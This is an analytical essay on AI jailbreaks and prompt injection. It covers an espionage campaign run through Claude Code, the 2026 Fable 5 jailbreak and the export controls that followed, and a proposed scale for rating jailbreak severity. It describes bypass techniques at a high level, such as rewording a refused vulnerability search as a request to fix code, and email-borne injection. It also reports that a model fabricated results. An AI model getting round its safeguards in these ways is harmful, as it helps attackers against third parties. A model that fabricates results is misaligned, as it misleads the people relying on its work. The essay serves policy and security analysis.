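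Magaziner came closest to asking about the jailbreak itself. He asked why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice the attack, and said that a request to look for vulnerabilities should raise "an instant flag". But honest security testers make the same request all the time. The wording gave Claude no reliable way to determine who owned a network, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless to defenders. Graham called this problem "one of the key issues with cybersecurity". When Magaziner asked what regulation would ensure adequate safeguards, Royal Hansen of Google described guidance that his company had published.

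Graham asked for more government testing of models, faster sharing of information about attacks, and better tools for defenders. He also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. He argued that the attackers had used an American model because it was among the best available, and that this had allowed Anthropic to detect and stop them. If attackers have an equally good Chinese model, he said, American companies "simply won't see the attacks coming". Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

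Better refusals received much less attention, although Graham said Anthropic had improved its classifiers for detecting hacking. Josh Brecheen, a Republican who chaired one of the two subcommittees, expected attackers to find other ways to get the technology even if American companies' safeguards worked.

### What the critics could not check

Anthropic published no "indicators of compromise", such as web addresses and file fingerprints, with its report. Companies that report on a hacking group usually include these so that other organisations can look for them on their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no "actionable intelligence" and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a hacking specialist known as djnn, who wrote that the paper "smells like bullshit"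 because outsiders could verify so little of it. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security company Volexity had published the previous month, which included technical evidence about another group believed to have links to China.

Jacob Klein, who led Anthropic's threat intelligence team, answered some of the criticism in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. That may have helped those organisations, but everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's word.

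The public evidence against China was also limited. Klein cited similarities to earlier Chinese operations and targets that would have suited China's Ministry of State Security. He also said the hackers worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Such a schedule is weak evidence, since an impostor could imitate it. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

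Responding to the charge that Anthropic had exaggerated the AI's independence, Klein conceded that people had built the software that ran the campaign, which he called the hardest part, and that Claude had to wait for a human to review its findings before it could start an attack. He described the operation as "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The estimate that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work depends on what counts as work. It covers "tactical" operations in the full report but the whole campaign in the summary. If the campaign includes the weeks or months people may have spent building the software, the AI's share was presumably smaller.

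Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cyber security agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up and which ones ordinary tools could have done just as well. Anthropic's comparison with a ten-person team is a partial answer, but Graham called it a "preliminary estimate", and neither he nor Klein explained how Anthropic calculated it.

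Other critics questioned the motives of the spies and of Anthropic. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use a closely monitored American product, and suggested that they had wanted Washington to notice. Graham's explanation, that they wanted the best model, is simpler. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Senator Chris Murphy that people seeking "regulatory capture" were manipulating him, and accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. LeCun had an interest in the argument because Meta gave such models away. Anthropic had one too, since its report promoted Claude's abilities while warning about them. But Anthropic also admitted that Claude's safeguards had failed and that the model had fabricated results, which a company concerned only with publicity might have left out.

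The jailbreak was one of the less disputed parts of Anthropic's account. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University told Live Science that many parts of the account were plausible but probably overstated. He listed the method of bypassing the safeguards among the details that "ring true", and thought the attack was worrying even if the AI had acted less independently than Anthropic claimed.

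### Intrusions and jailbreaks in 2026

More cases followed, including the early 2026 intrusion that Nguyen and colleagues cited. In September 2026 Anthropic published another report, *Countering misuse of AI*. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and hacking groups, links that report to 37 group labels and the November 2025 report to one. Anthropic was clearly tracking many groups besides GTG-1002, although the labels are not a count of break-ins, since misuse covers more than hacking.

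These cases did not immediately change how institutions treated jailbreaks. CAISI's January 2026 request for information on agent security, issued only eight weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, excluded the misuse of agents in cyberattacks. OpenAI's new bounty in March still excluded jailbreaks in general. In a written answer added to the hearing record in 2026, Graham again asked Congress to give CAISI permanent legal authority and to set up formal channels for sharing information about attacks. He cited the campaign as proof that hackers were probing the best models, but did not call it a jailbreak.

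Government tests came closer to what the attackers had done. CAISI's July 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2 included hacking tasks with no stated malicious purpose, and the model never refused them. GTG-1002 had exploited the same weakness, though CAISI could have included such tasks for other reasons. By then, concern about jailbreaks and hacking had led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5.

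## The Fable 5 jailbreak and the US export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one AI model in two versions. It offered Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, which had much weaker safeguards, to a few trusted partners to find and repair software flaws. Within three days a jailbreak of Fable 5 had led the US government to restrict both versions, and Anthropic had switched them off worldwide.

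| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump issues an executive order on advanced AI and security |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells officials about the jailbreak |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 14 to 16 June | Anthropic's technical staff hold talks in Washington, without agreement |
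| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

### How a phone call led to export controls

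Officials had been nervous about Mythos since April, when Anthropic gave an earlier version to selected companies. It could find unknown software flaws and combine them into complete attacks, and Anthropic had said that such models were too dangerous for general release. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, relay a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

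The executive order of 2 June had set out a milder policy. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and notes that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after the order. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order, while Anthropic said it had explicit government approval for the release. The two sides evidently disagreed about what the order required.

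Accounts of how the government learned of the jailbreak also differ. Herrera and Nolan's sources said that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it on a scheduled call about something else, and that officials then sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about other companies' models too. But a source told Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap*, that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials, but not what those companies said. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had no obvious reason to want the models withdrawn.

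On 12 June Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and other officials held three calls with Amodei. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without giving details. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If Anthropic's source is right about the time of the call, officials could have spent several hours pressing the company that afternoon, but not that morning.

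The letter required Anthropic to get a government licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. The second case is a "deemed export" under US law, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it even if the person never leaves the country. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not order a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

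Lawyers doubted that the government had the power to issue the order. In a congressional letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the legal basis and called the order a significant new use of the act. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the legal authorities in the letter were never designed for AI systems open to the public, especially those that users reach only over the internet.

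### Why officials thought the jailbreak exposed Mythos

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, made the government's case most fully in public that weekend. As Nolan reported, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He said the administration then imposed the controls reluctantly and hoped to see Fable 5 back on sale as soon as possible.

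Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release. Amazon's researchers had got past some of those safeguards within days. Axios' sources said the Amazon report showed how to reach parts of Mythos that threatened national security. According to Cai and Haslett, a White House official said the government had shown the findings to the NSA and felt it had "proof".

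Officials also responded to Anthropic's warning that applying the same standard to every company would halt new releases across the industry. One told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because none was as capable as Mythos, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration first. On this view, a jailbreak's importance depends on how capable the model is, so a trick that was harmless on ChatGPT in 2022 might be intolerable on Fable 5.

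The weak step in the argument is the inference that bypassing some safeguards exposed Mythos. Getting a model to do one task it had refused does not necessarily unlock the rest, and officials published nothing to show that Amazon's researchers had obtained help that only Mythos could give. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks.

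Other grievances may have influenced the decision. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied a connection, but Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favoured stricter AI rules, questioned whether national security was the real motive. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the administration would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic denies refusing to resolve it.

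The jailbreak at least prompted the order. Sacks named it as the reason within two days, the clearest case since 2022 of a government official linking a specific decision to a specific jailbreak. But the NSA's earlier lobbying and the dispute over the telecoms firm suggest that parts of the government were ready to act before Amazon's researchers began testing.

### The argument that it was ordinary defensive work

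Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty specialist who runs Luta Security, and she described it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had asked Fable 5 to look for security problems in open-source code with known flaws and in new code where they had planted flaws. When Fable 5 refused, they reworded the request, asking it to fix the code, and after several manual steps they had scripts that tested the fixes.

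Moussouris argued that defenders do this every day: they find a flaw, fix it and check that the fix works. "That is not a guardrail bypass," she wrote. In her view, a model that cannot help with those steps is of little use to defenders, and nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

Anthropic tested whether weaker models could find the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in the tests described in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found them. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, who could use one of the other models.

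On 12 June, Anthropic said that the technique had identified a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that such demonstrations, known as "proofs of concept", were central to Amazon's concerns, citing people familiar with them. Security teams write proofs of concept to understand flaws, but attackers can also use them to develop attacks. In a later post, Anthropic listed developing exploits among the high-risk tasks that Fable 5 should block. Anthropic's description of the whole technique as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" therefore fits the repairs better than it fits the exploit code.

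The example still seems to have given attackers little. Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. But the comparison covers only the code that Amazon's researchers used. If the same rewording had worked on much harder code, Fable 5 might have found flaws that the weaker models would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but outsiders could not check this against the report. Kahn (2026) noted in *‘Fix this code’* that Fable 5 had to find flaws to fix them, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses.

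Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". News reports gave very different numbers of signatories because people kept adding their names:

- Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 by the evening of Sunday 14 June.
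- Defense One (2026) wrote "30-plus" in a story about the letter's publication on Monday, probably from an earlier version of the list.
- On Monday afternoon Kahn gave a figure of about 100, and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* later gave more than 120.
- By Tuesday 16 June, Axios put the number at nearly 150.

The signatories included well-known specialists from Nvidia, Sophos and Veracode. But Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, and that her colleagues had signed without seeing it. The number of signatories is good evidence that security professionals valued these models and distrusted the order, but it is little help in judging what Amazon found.

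### The parallel with the Wassenaar controls

Moussouris had seen export controls hurt defenders before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among the United States and dozens of other countries to coordinate export controls on weapons and on technology with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software", or tools for breaking into computers. They worded the rule so broadly that it also covered researchers who warn a foreign company about a flaw and teams who share samples of an attack while trying to stop it. Having to get a licence could have delayed this work. Moussouris served in the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the text and won exemptions for defensive activity.

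She thought the 2026 order repeated a mistake of the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and software companies shipped weaker versions that criminals could break. Attackers and defenders use the same knowledge in computer security, she argued, so restricting it hinders defenders, who obey the rules, while attackers turn to foreign or open-weight models. She joked about printing Amazon's prompt on T-shirts labelled as munitions, as campaigners against the encryption rules had done with a few lines of code.

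The parallel with the Wassenaar rule holds for the effect on defenders, since Mythos 5's approved partners abroad lost access along with everyone else, but the two measures were less alike in purpose. The Wassenaar rule was meant to last and covered a whole class of software. The order named two models from one company and was in force for 18 days, and officials presented it as a way to force a repair. Officials could also reply that intrusion software in 2013 still needed a skilled user, while they feared that Mythos could do much of that user's work.

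### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

In his calls with officials, Amodei relied on the distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks, which few people outside the field would have known. He argued that Amazon had found a narrow one, which posed less risk than a method for using Fable 5 with no safeguards. According to Cai and Haslett, Bessent and Cairncross were not persuaded.

Anthropic had built its defences around this distinction. It had said at the launch that it did not believe anyone could yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so it tried to ensure that any jailbreak found with little effort would be narrow and that any universal one would be very hard to find. It also used monitoring, and kept customers' data for 30 days so that its staff could investigate attacks. In the weeks before the release, the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers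 had attacked the safeguards for what Anthropic described as thousands of hours in total, without finding a universal jailbreak.

The standard came from an earlier trial of Constitutional Classifiers, safety classifiers that Anthropic trained using a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic published the work in early 2025. It had invited outsiders to attack a prototype, and 183 participants spent over 3,000 hours on it. They received ten forbidden questions, and Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it produced detailed answers to all ten. Nobody found one, but the prototype was impractical. Anthropic said it used a lot of computing power and "refused too many harmless queries", a phrase that Moussouris later quoted against the company.

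A defence can pass this test and still fail to stop someone who wants to make one weapon, because that person needs the answer to only one question. Willison's objection that a 99% defence is a failure in security applies here too. Anthropic can reply that a serious attack usually takes many steps. A criminal who gets help with only one of them must do the rest unaided or find a new jailbreak each time, and each attempt gives Anthropic another chance to detect the misuse. That reply is convincing for a long hacking campaign but less so for a task where the main obstacle is one missing fact.

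The disagreement also shows that officials and Anthropic had little shared language for discussing jailbreaks. According to press accounts, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many experts believe no company can build. Anthropic expected some narrow bypasses, much as a bank expects some fraud. An official who had just heard that the model was too dangerous for the public may have taken the word "narrow" as an excuse.

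### The safety margin and the cost of the fix

Fable 5's classifiers have to sort requests that often look alike, which Anthropic divides into four groups. The first is prohibited uses, such as ransomware, which the classifiers should always block. The second is high-risk dual-use tasks, such as breaking into a network to test it. These are part of a security tester's normal job, but the classifiers block them too because Anthropic cannot yet tell who is asking. The third is low-risk dual-use tasks, which include finding flaws that other models can already find. The fourth is benign work, such as debugging a program or repairing a known flaw.

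A classifier set to block only dangerous requests would miss some of them, because it makes mistakes near the boundary. Anthropic therefore sets the boundary wider to block many requests that are probably harmless as well, and calls this extra zone the safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and security professionals joked on launch day about what the model would not do.

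Because of the margin, someone who gets past the classifier may only reach a request that Anthropic would have allowed if it could more reliably tell harmless requests from dangerous ones. Anthropic says Amazon's technique falls into this category. The researchers did get around a refusal, as officials said, but the refused task was not necessarily dangerous. The larger a company makes its margin, the more of these harmless jailbreaks people can find, and each looks like a broken safeguard to outsiders.

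To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, and notifies users when it blocks a request. Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, the government's testers were less worried than the order implied, but only Anthropic's summary of their view is public.

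The company admitted that the new classifier would block harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. When attacks are rare, even a low error rate can block far more harmless requests than attacks. For example, if ten of 100,000 coding requests come from attackers, a classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests would block about 1,000 of them to stop at most ten attacks. That could be justified if each attack might shut down a hospital, but may not be if the attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

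An attacker could probably still get the same help in this case. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. The fix stopped a particular behaviour in Fable 5 but did little to keep it from an attacker, so it did more to meet the government's demand than to reduce any danger.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that her warning had come true. She expected that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos 5, so their staff would get help from a weaker model whenever routine work triggered the filter. She also feared that other American companies would adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid similar orders. Her example of oversensitivity involved a different classifier, a biological weapons filter triggered by a question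 about bee flatulence. A columnist for the law firm Steptoe likewise found Fable 5 "even touchier than before" after its return, but the blocked questions he described were about drug patents. Both anecdotes show that users were annoyed, but they don't establish how much the cyber fix hindered legitimate work.

### The terms of the return

By 16 June the talks in Washington had reached an impasse. Two days later Politico reported that the sides were working on a deal that would include a joint method for judging when a jailbreak was dangerous. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. When the controls ended on 30 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured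 the model's "alignment" with US interests.

Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also asked for binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers. It had said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

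OpenAI also adjusted, first offering its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved, while saying that such a process should not become the long-term default. A person familiar with the affair had told Axios that the export order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime". The jailbreak had thus helped make a voluntary framework hard for companies to refuse, although the executive order itself had not changed.

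Politicians outside the United States drew a different lesson, about dependence on American suppliers, and how the model had been jailbroken hardly mattered to them. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others could unplug any infrastructure they controlled. The British MP Al Carns pointed out that hospitals and companies had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable.

### How the severity scale works

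During the dispute, neither side had an agreed measure of a jailbreak's severity. In July Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria.

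| Criterion | What the assessor asks | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond tools they already have? | It speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | One method works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the method into a working attack? | It works on the first or second try |
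| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker learn the method? | It is already public |

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. They might raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer had no quick way to stop the jailbreak. If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the assessment stops and the result is CJS-0.

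Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 in software that many programs use to record their activity. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, capability gain would have been well above zero, and the assessor would have gone on to score the other three criteria. If the same jailbreak produced the same result today, capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

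By the same reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests are right. It was easy to use and, after a week of headlines, very easy to discover, but neither fact would count because weaker models could match what it produced. Officials had focused on how easily the safeguard failed and how powerful the model was. Anthropic's scale starts with what the attacker gained, which favours Anthropic's side of the argument. That does not make the scale wrong, and Amazon, whose researchers wrote the report, is helping to draft it. But Anthropic has just lost a product for 18 days, so it has an interest in which jailbreaks are rated zero.

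The rule also makes one company's rating depend on its competitors. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published by the non-profit FAR.AI on 29 July, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, but the testers jailbroke xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. If assessors count jailbroken rivals among an attacker's existing tools, a company with poor safeguards lowers the severity rating of jailbreaks in other companies' models. Assessors could avoid this by comparing a jailbroken model only with tools that need no jailbreak, although a real attacker would use whichever option was cheapest.

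FAR.AI's dollar measure accounts for how hard the tester had to work, which the attack success rates of 2025 did not. It does not show whether the original Fable 5 would have resisted the attacks, because the tests came after Anthropic had added its new classifier.

Software security already had a scoring system of this kind, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looked for lessons in two decades of experience with CVSS and related systems. A common scale gives people the same questions, but they can still answer them differently. Microsoft, for example, gave EchoLeak a higher CVSS score than US government analysts did. A common scale for jailbreaks would still help outside testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that companies dispute the severity of testers' reports.

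On 10 November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, had proposed CVSS-style ratings for jailbreaks. The proposal closely follows Anthropic's draft, grading a jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easily someone can use it.

### Whether the scale covers prompt injection

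Anthropic designed its scale for a user who gets a model to help with hacking. Its draft defines a jailbreak as an unusual way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards and does not mention prompt injection. It explicitly excludes some other attacks, such as getting Claude to reveal its hidden instructions, which is excluded because Anthropic publishes them anyway.

EchoLeak shows why the scale would not transfer easily. The attacker could obtain a company's private documents by sending an email. One assessor might score capability gain at zero, since the attacker learned nothing about hacking from Copilot, and stop there with a rating of CJS-0. Another might give a high score because the attacker could read files that had been out of reach. None of the four criteria covers what the victim loses or whether the victim has to click on anything, both of which CVSS takes into account.

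It makes sense to treat jailbreaks separately from prompt injection. A prompt injection in an email assistant is a product flaw, and companies can already score it as one, but nobody had a scale for jailbreaks whose victims are third parties. The Frontier Model Forum had discussed prompt injection in a separate brief on securing agents. Problems would arise mainly if officials treated the new jailbreak scale as a measure of AI security in general.

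The executive order of 2 June also set up a clearinghouse in which government agencies would handle reports of vulnerabilities, and Axios expected it to sort reports of both jailbreaks and prompt injections. An official there who received reports of Amazon's findings and EchoLeak in the same week would need to know that a low rating on the jailbreak scale does not indicate whether an outsider can read a company's email.

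## Whether the framing helped or hindered

In June 2026 the US government restricted Fable 5 because of a jailbreak that officials had heard about the day before. Microsoft had taken about four months to fix EchoLeak, a flaw that let a stranger take a company's documents by sending an email. The table compares these two demonstrations with six others.

| Demonstration | Who could see themselves as a victim | Who had to act | What changed | Time taken |
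|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN, 2022 | Nobody in particular | OpenAI | The original prompt stopped working, and users reworded it | Days |
| Sydney, 2023 | A columnist, who was unsettled | Microsoft | Shorter conversations | About two days after the column |
| Attacks on Bing Chat through web pages, 2023 | Bing users | Microsoft | It closed one route for stealing data | About ten weeks after the report of that route |
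| DEF CON contest, 2023 | People whom false or biased answers might mislead or insult | AI companies and the White House | A federal definition of red-teaming, which the contest may have influenced | Under three months |
| Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Nobody in particular | Governments | Bans on government devices, mostly over data going to China | Four days in Australia, with no sign that the test was the cause |
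| EchoLeak, 2025 | Any company using Copilot | Microsoft | A repaired product | About four months |
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | A handful of real organisations | Anthropic, then Congress | Banned accounts and a hearing | Ten days for the bans, five weeks from disclosure to hearing |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Nobody identified, but possibly any target of hackers | The US government, then Anthropic | Export controls, then a stricter classifier | One day to impose the controls, 18 to lift them |

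Responses were quick when someone could act at once, such as by changing a setting, banning a customer or signing an order. The two slow responses required engineers to find and close a path through a product. The seriousness of the harm does not explain the difference. Microsoft dealt with Sydney's declarations of love much faster than with either data theft, but Anthropic also acted within days against the espionage campaign, which had real victims, because it could close the attackers' accounts.

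These demonstrations are also a biased sample, since all of them became well known. They can't show how many others went unnoticed, or whether those would have received attention if they had been presented differently.

### Counting the attention

The best published count covers research papers. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks used a language model to list the attacks mentioned in 932 papers on language model security, dating from 2023 to the first half of 2026. They found jailbreaking in 712 papers and prompt injection in 192, with some papers covering both. The prompt injection count may leave out some direct injections, because the team used the term for attacks that arrive through outside material.

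From the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2026, the share of the distinct attacks meant to get past a model's safety training fell from 92% to 74%, while the share meant to hijack a system or its tools rose from 5% to 16%. The number of attacks of both kinds grew, so jailbreak research did not stop work on hijacking from expanding, though it may have slowed that expansion.

The ratio of 712 to 192 is less reliable than it looks, because the papers came from a database that does not publish its selection criteria. When Iyer and colleagues checked the database against another survey, it contained only 8 of the 26 relevant papers. They argue that if it favours well-studied attacks, the neglected ones are even more neglected than their figures show. The opposite seems more likely, because if the database includes too many jailbreak papers, the true ratio is closer to even.

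Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of news stories. A keyword search would not produce a good one, because writers used the terms interchangeably from the start. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) records that "jailbreak" soon came to mean the same as "prompt injection" on social media. To get a good count, someone would have to read each story and work out who was attacking whom.

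Surveys suggest that security managers are increasingly worried about data. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 34% of respondents named data leaks as their leading concern about generative AI, up from 22% a year earlier, while the share who named attackers' growing abilities fell from 47% to 29%. According to Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 92% of security leaders were concerned about how AI agents would affect security. Evanta (2026) found that "Enabling and Protecting AI" was the top priority among more than 1,600 security chiefs, but that option was new to the survey and combines using AI with securing it.

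BetaNews' *Human risk and Gen AI-driven data loss top CISO concerns* reports that 80% of American security chiefs feared losing customer data through public AI services. They may not have been worried about prompt injection, since an employee can leak data without any attacker by pasting a customer list into a chatbot. None of these figures separates jailbreaks from prompt injection, so they don't show which attack the managers had in mind.

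Spending figures have the same problem. In August the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that organisations would spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026, 83% more than the year before. It divided this into categories such as application security and usage control, with almost half under "other", so readers can't tell how much of the money goes to stopping forbidden answers and how much to protecting agents. In May Gartner (2026) had forecast total AI spending of about $2.6 trillion for the year. If the two forecasts are comparable, organisations spend roughly $1.10 on securing AI for every $1,000 they spend on AI.

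### The argument that it helped

Anyone could paste the DAN prompt into ChatGPT and see within a minute that its refusals were unreliable, without technical knowledge or having to trust a researcher. This also happened while chatbots could do little except talk, so most of the failures mildly embarrassed OpenAI without harming its users. If people had first learned that safeguards fail from an agent with access to their email, the failures would have done far more harm.

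Prompt injection is much harder to explain to a stranger. In *AI's Security Crisis*, an episode of the podcast Screaming in the Cloud, Willison remarked that he had just spent about five minutes describing the problem, and predicted that people would fall victim to any vulnerability that takes so long to explain. Someone who has already seen a chatbot talked out of its rules needs a shorter explanation, because they only have to learn that the persuasive text can come from someone other than the user. David C's 2023 warning for the NCSC took this approach, moving from an embarrassing chatbot to a robbed bank customer. Giardina relied on the same familiarity when he used Sydney's fame to publicise an attack delivered through a web page.

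Neither man said outright that the early publicity had been good for security, though both implied it. The jailbreaker who told Inie and colleagues that screenshots were a public warning came closer to saying so.

Explicit defenders of jailbreaking mostly discuss its value to research. In *Jailbreaking*, an article for the KU Leuven group Blue41, Van hamme wrote that "Companies do not care about jailbreaking" and that he could not entirely disagree. He reasoned that a jailbroken chatbot revealed little that a search engine would not, and that a serious criminal could download a model with its refusals already removed. He still defended the research as a "testing ground", because controlling what models do will matter much more once they handle payments and email. Some of Rando's colleagues similarly told him that even minor jailbreak papers bring people into the field.

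Jailbreak research also taught developers about their own products. In a December 2023 interview with the analyst firm RedMonk, Willison recalled asking someone at OpenAI about the automated jailbreaks that Zou and colleagues had developed on open models, which also worked on ChatGPT. The employee said this had come as a complete surprise. The method became a standard reference, and Iyer and colleagues found it in 376 papers under 29 different names.

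A jailbreak shows that a model will break its maker's rules for a determined user, but not that it may obey a stranger while its user is doing nothing unusual, which is what an office manager with an AI email assistant needs to know. Many organisations do not seem to have learned even the general lesson that AI models can be insecure. The World Economic Forum found that, three years after DAN, about a third still had no process for checking the security of AI tools before deploying them.

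### The argument that it hindered

Willison is the main advocate of the opposite view, and the RedMonk interview is his fullest early statement of it. His interviewer, Kate Holterhoff, shared his concern and said that people often confuse moderation with security. Willison (2023) announced the interview in *Recommendations to help mitigate prompt injection*, where he called the industry's response to the problem "pretty disappointing".

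Willison's argument goes beyond his 2024 complaint about terms. Keeping a chatbot polite and keeping data safe require different standards of success. A company can train a model to refuse racist requests and accept that the training will sometimes fail and lead to an embarrassing screenshot. A team that learned about AI security from such cases will naturally look for a better-trained model or filter and judge it by its average score. Willison has complained that AI specialists "instantly jump to AI as the solution" when he describes prompt injection.

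On this account, the framing did damage even when people took AI security seriously, because it led them to choose the wrong kind of defence. A filter that catches 99% of attacks sounds like a success to someone who thinks of jailbreaks as a way to get rude poems, but a determined attacker can keep trying until one attack gets through.

Willison's best example came from Meta. Its guide that misdefined prompt injection was part of Purple Llama, a project whose safety tools, Willison said, had no effect on the problem. The DEF CON contest also fits his account, since 19 of its 21 challenges were about things a model should not say.

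But Willison thought Meta had left out prompt injection because it did not know how to fix it, and he said that the big AI laboratories understood the problem. He can tell people how to repair an ordinary flaw in their website, but he had no fix to offer for prompt injection, and he regretted having to tell people not to build things. A company without a fix might prefer to talk about offensive content, where it has something to sell or give away, even if nobody there has confused that problem with prompt injection.

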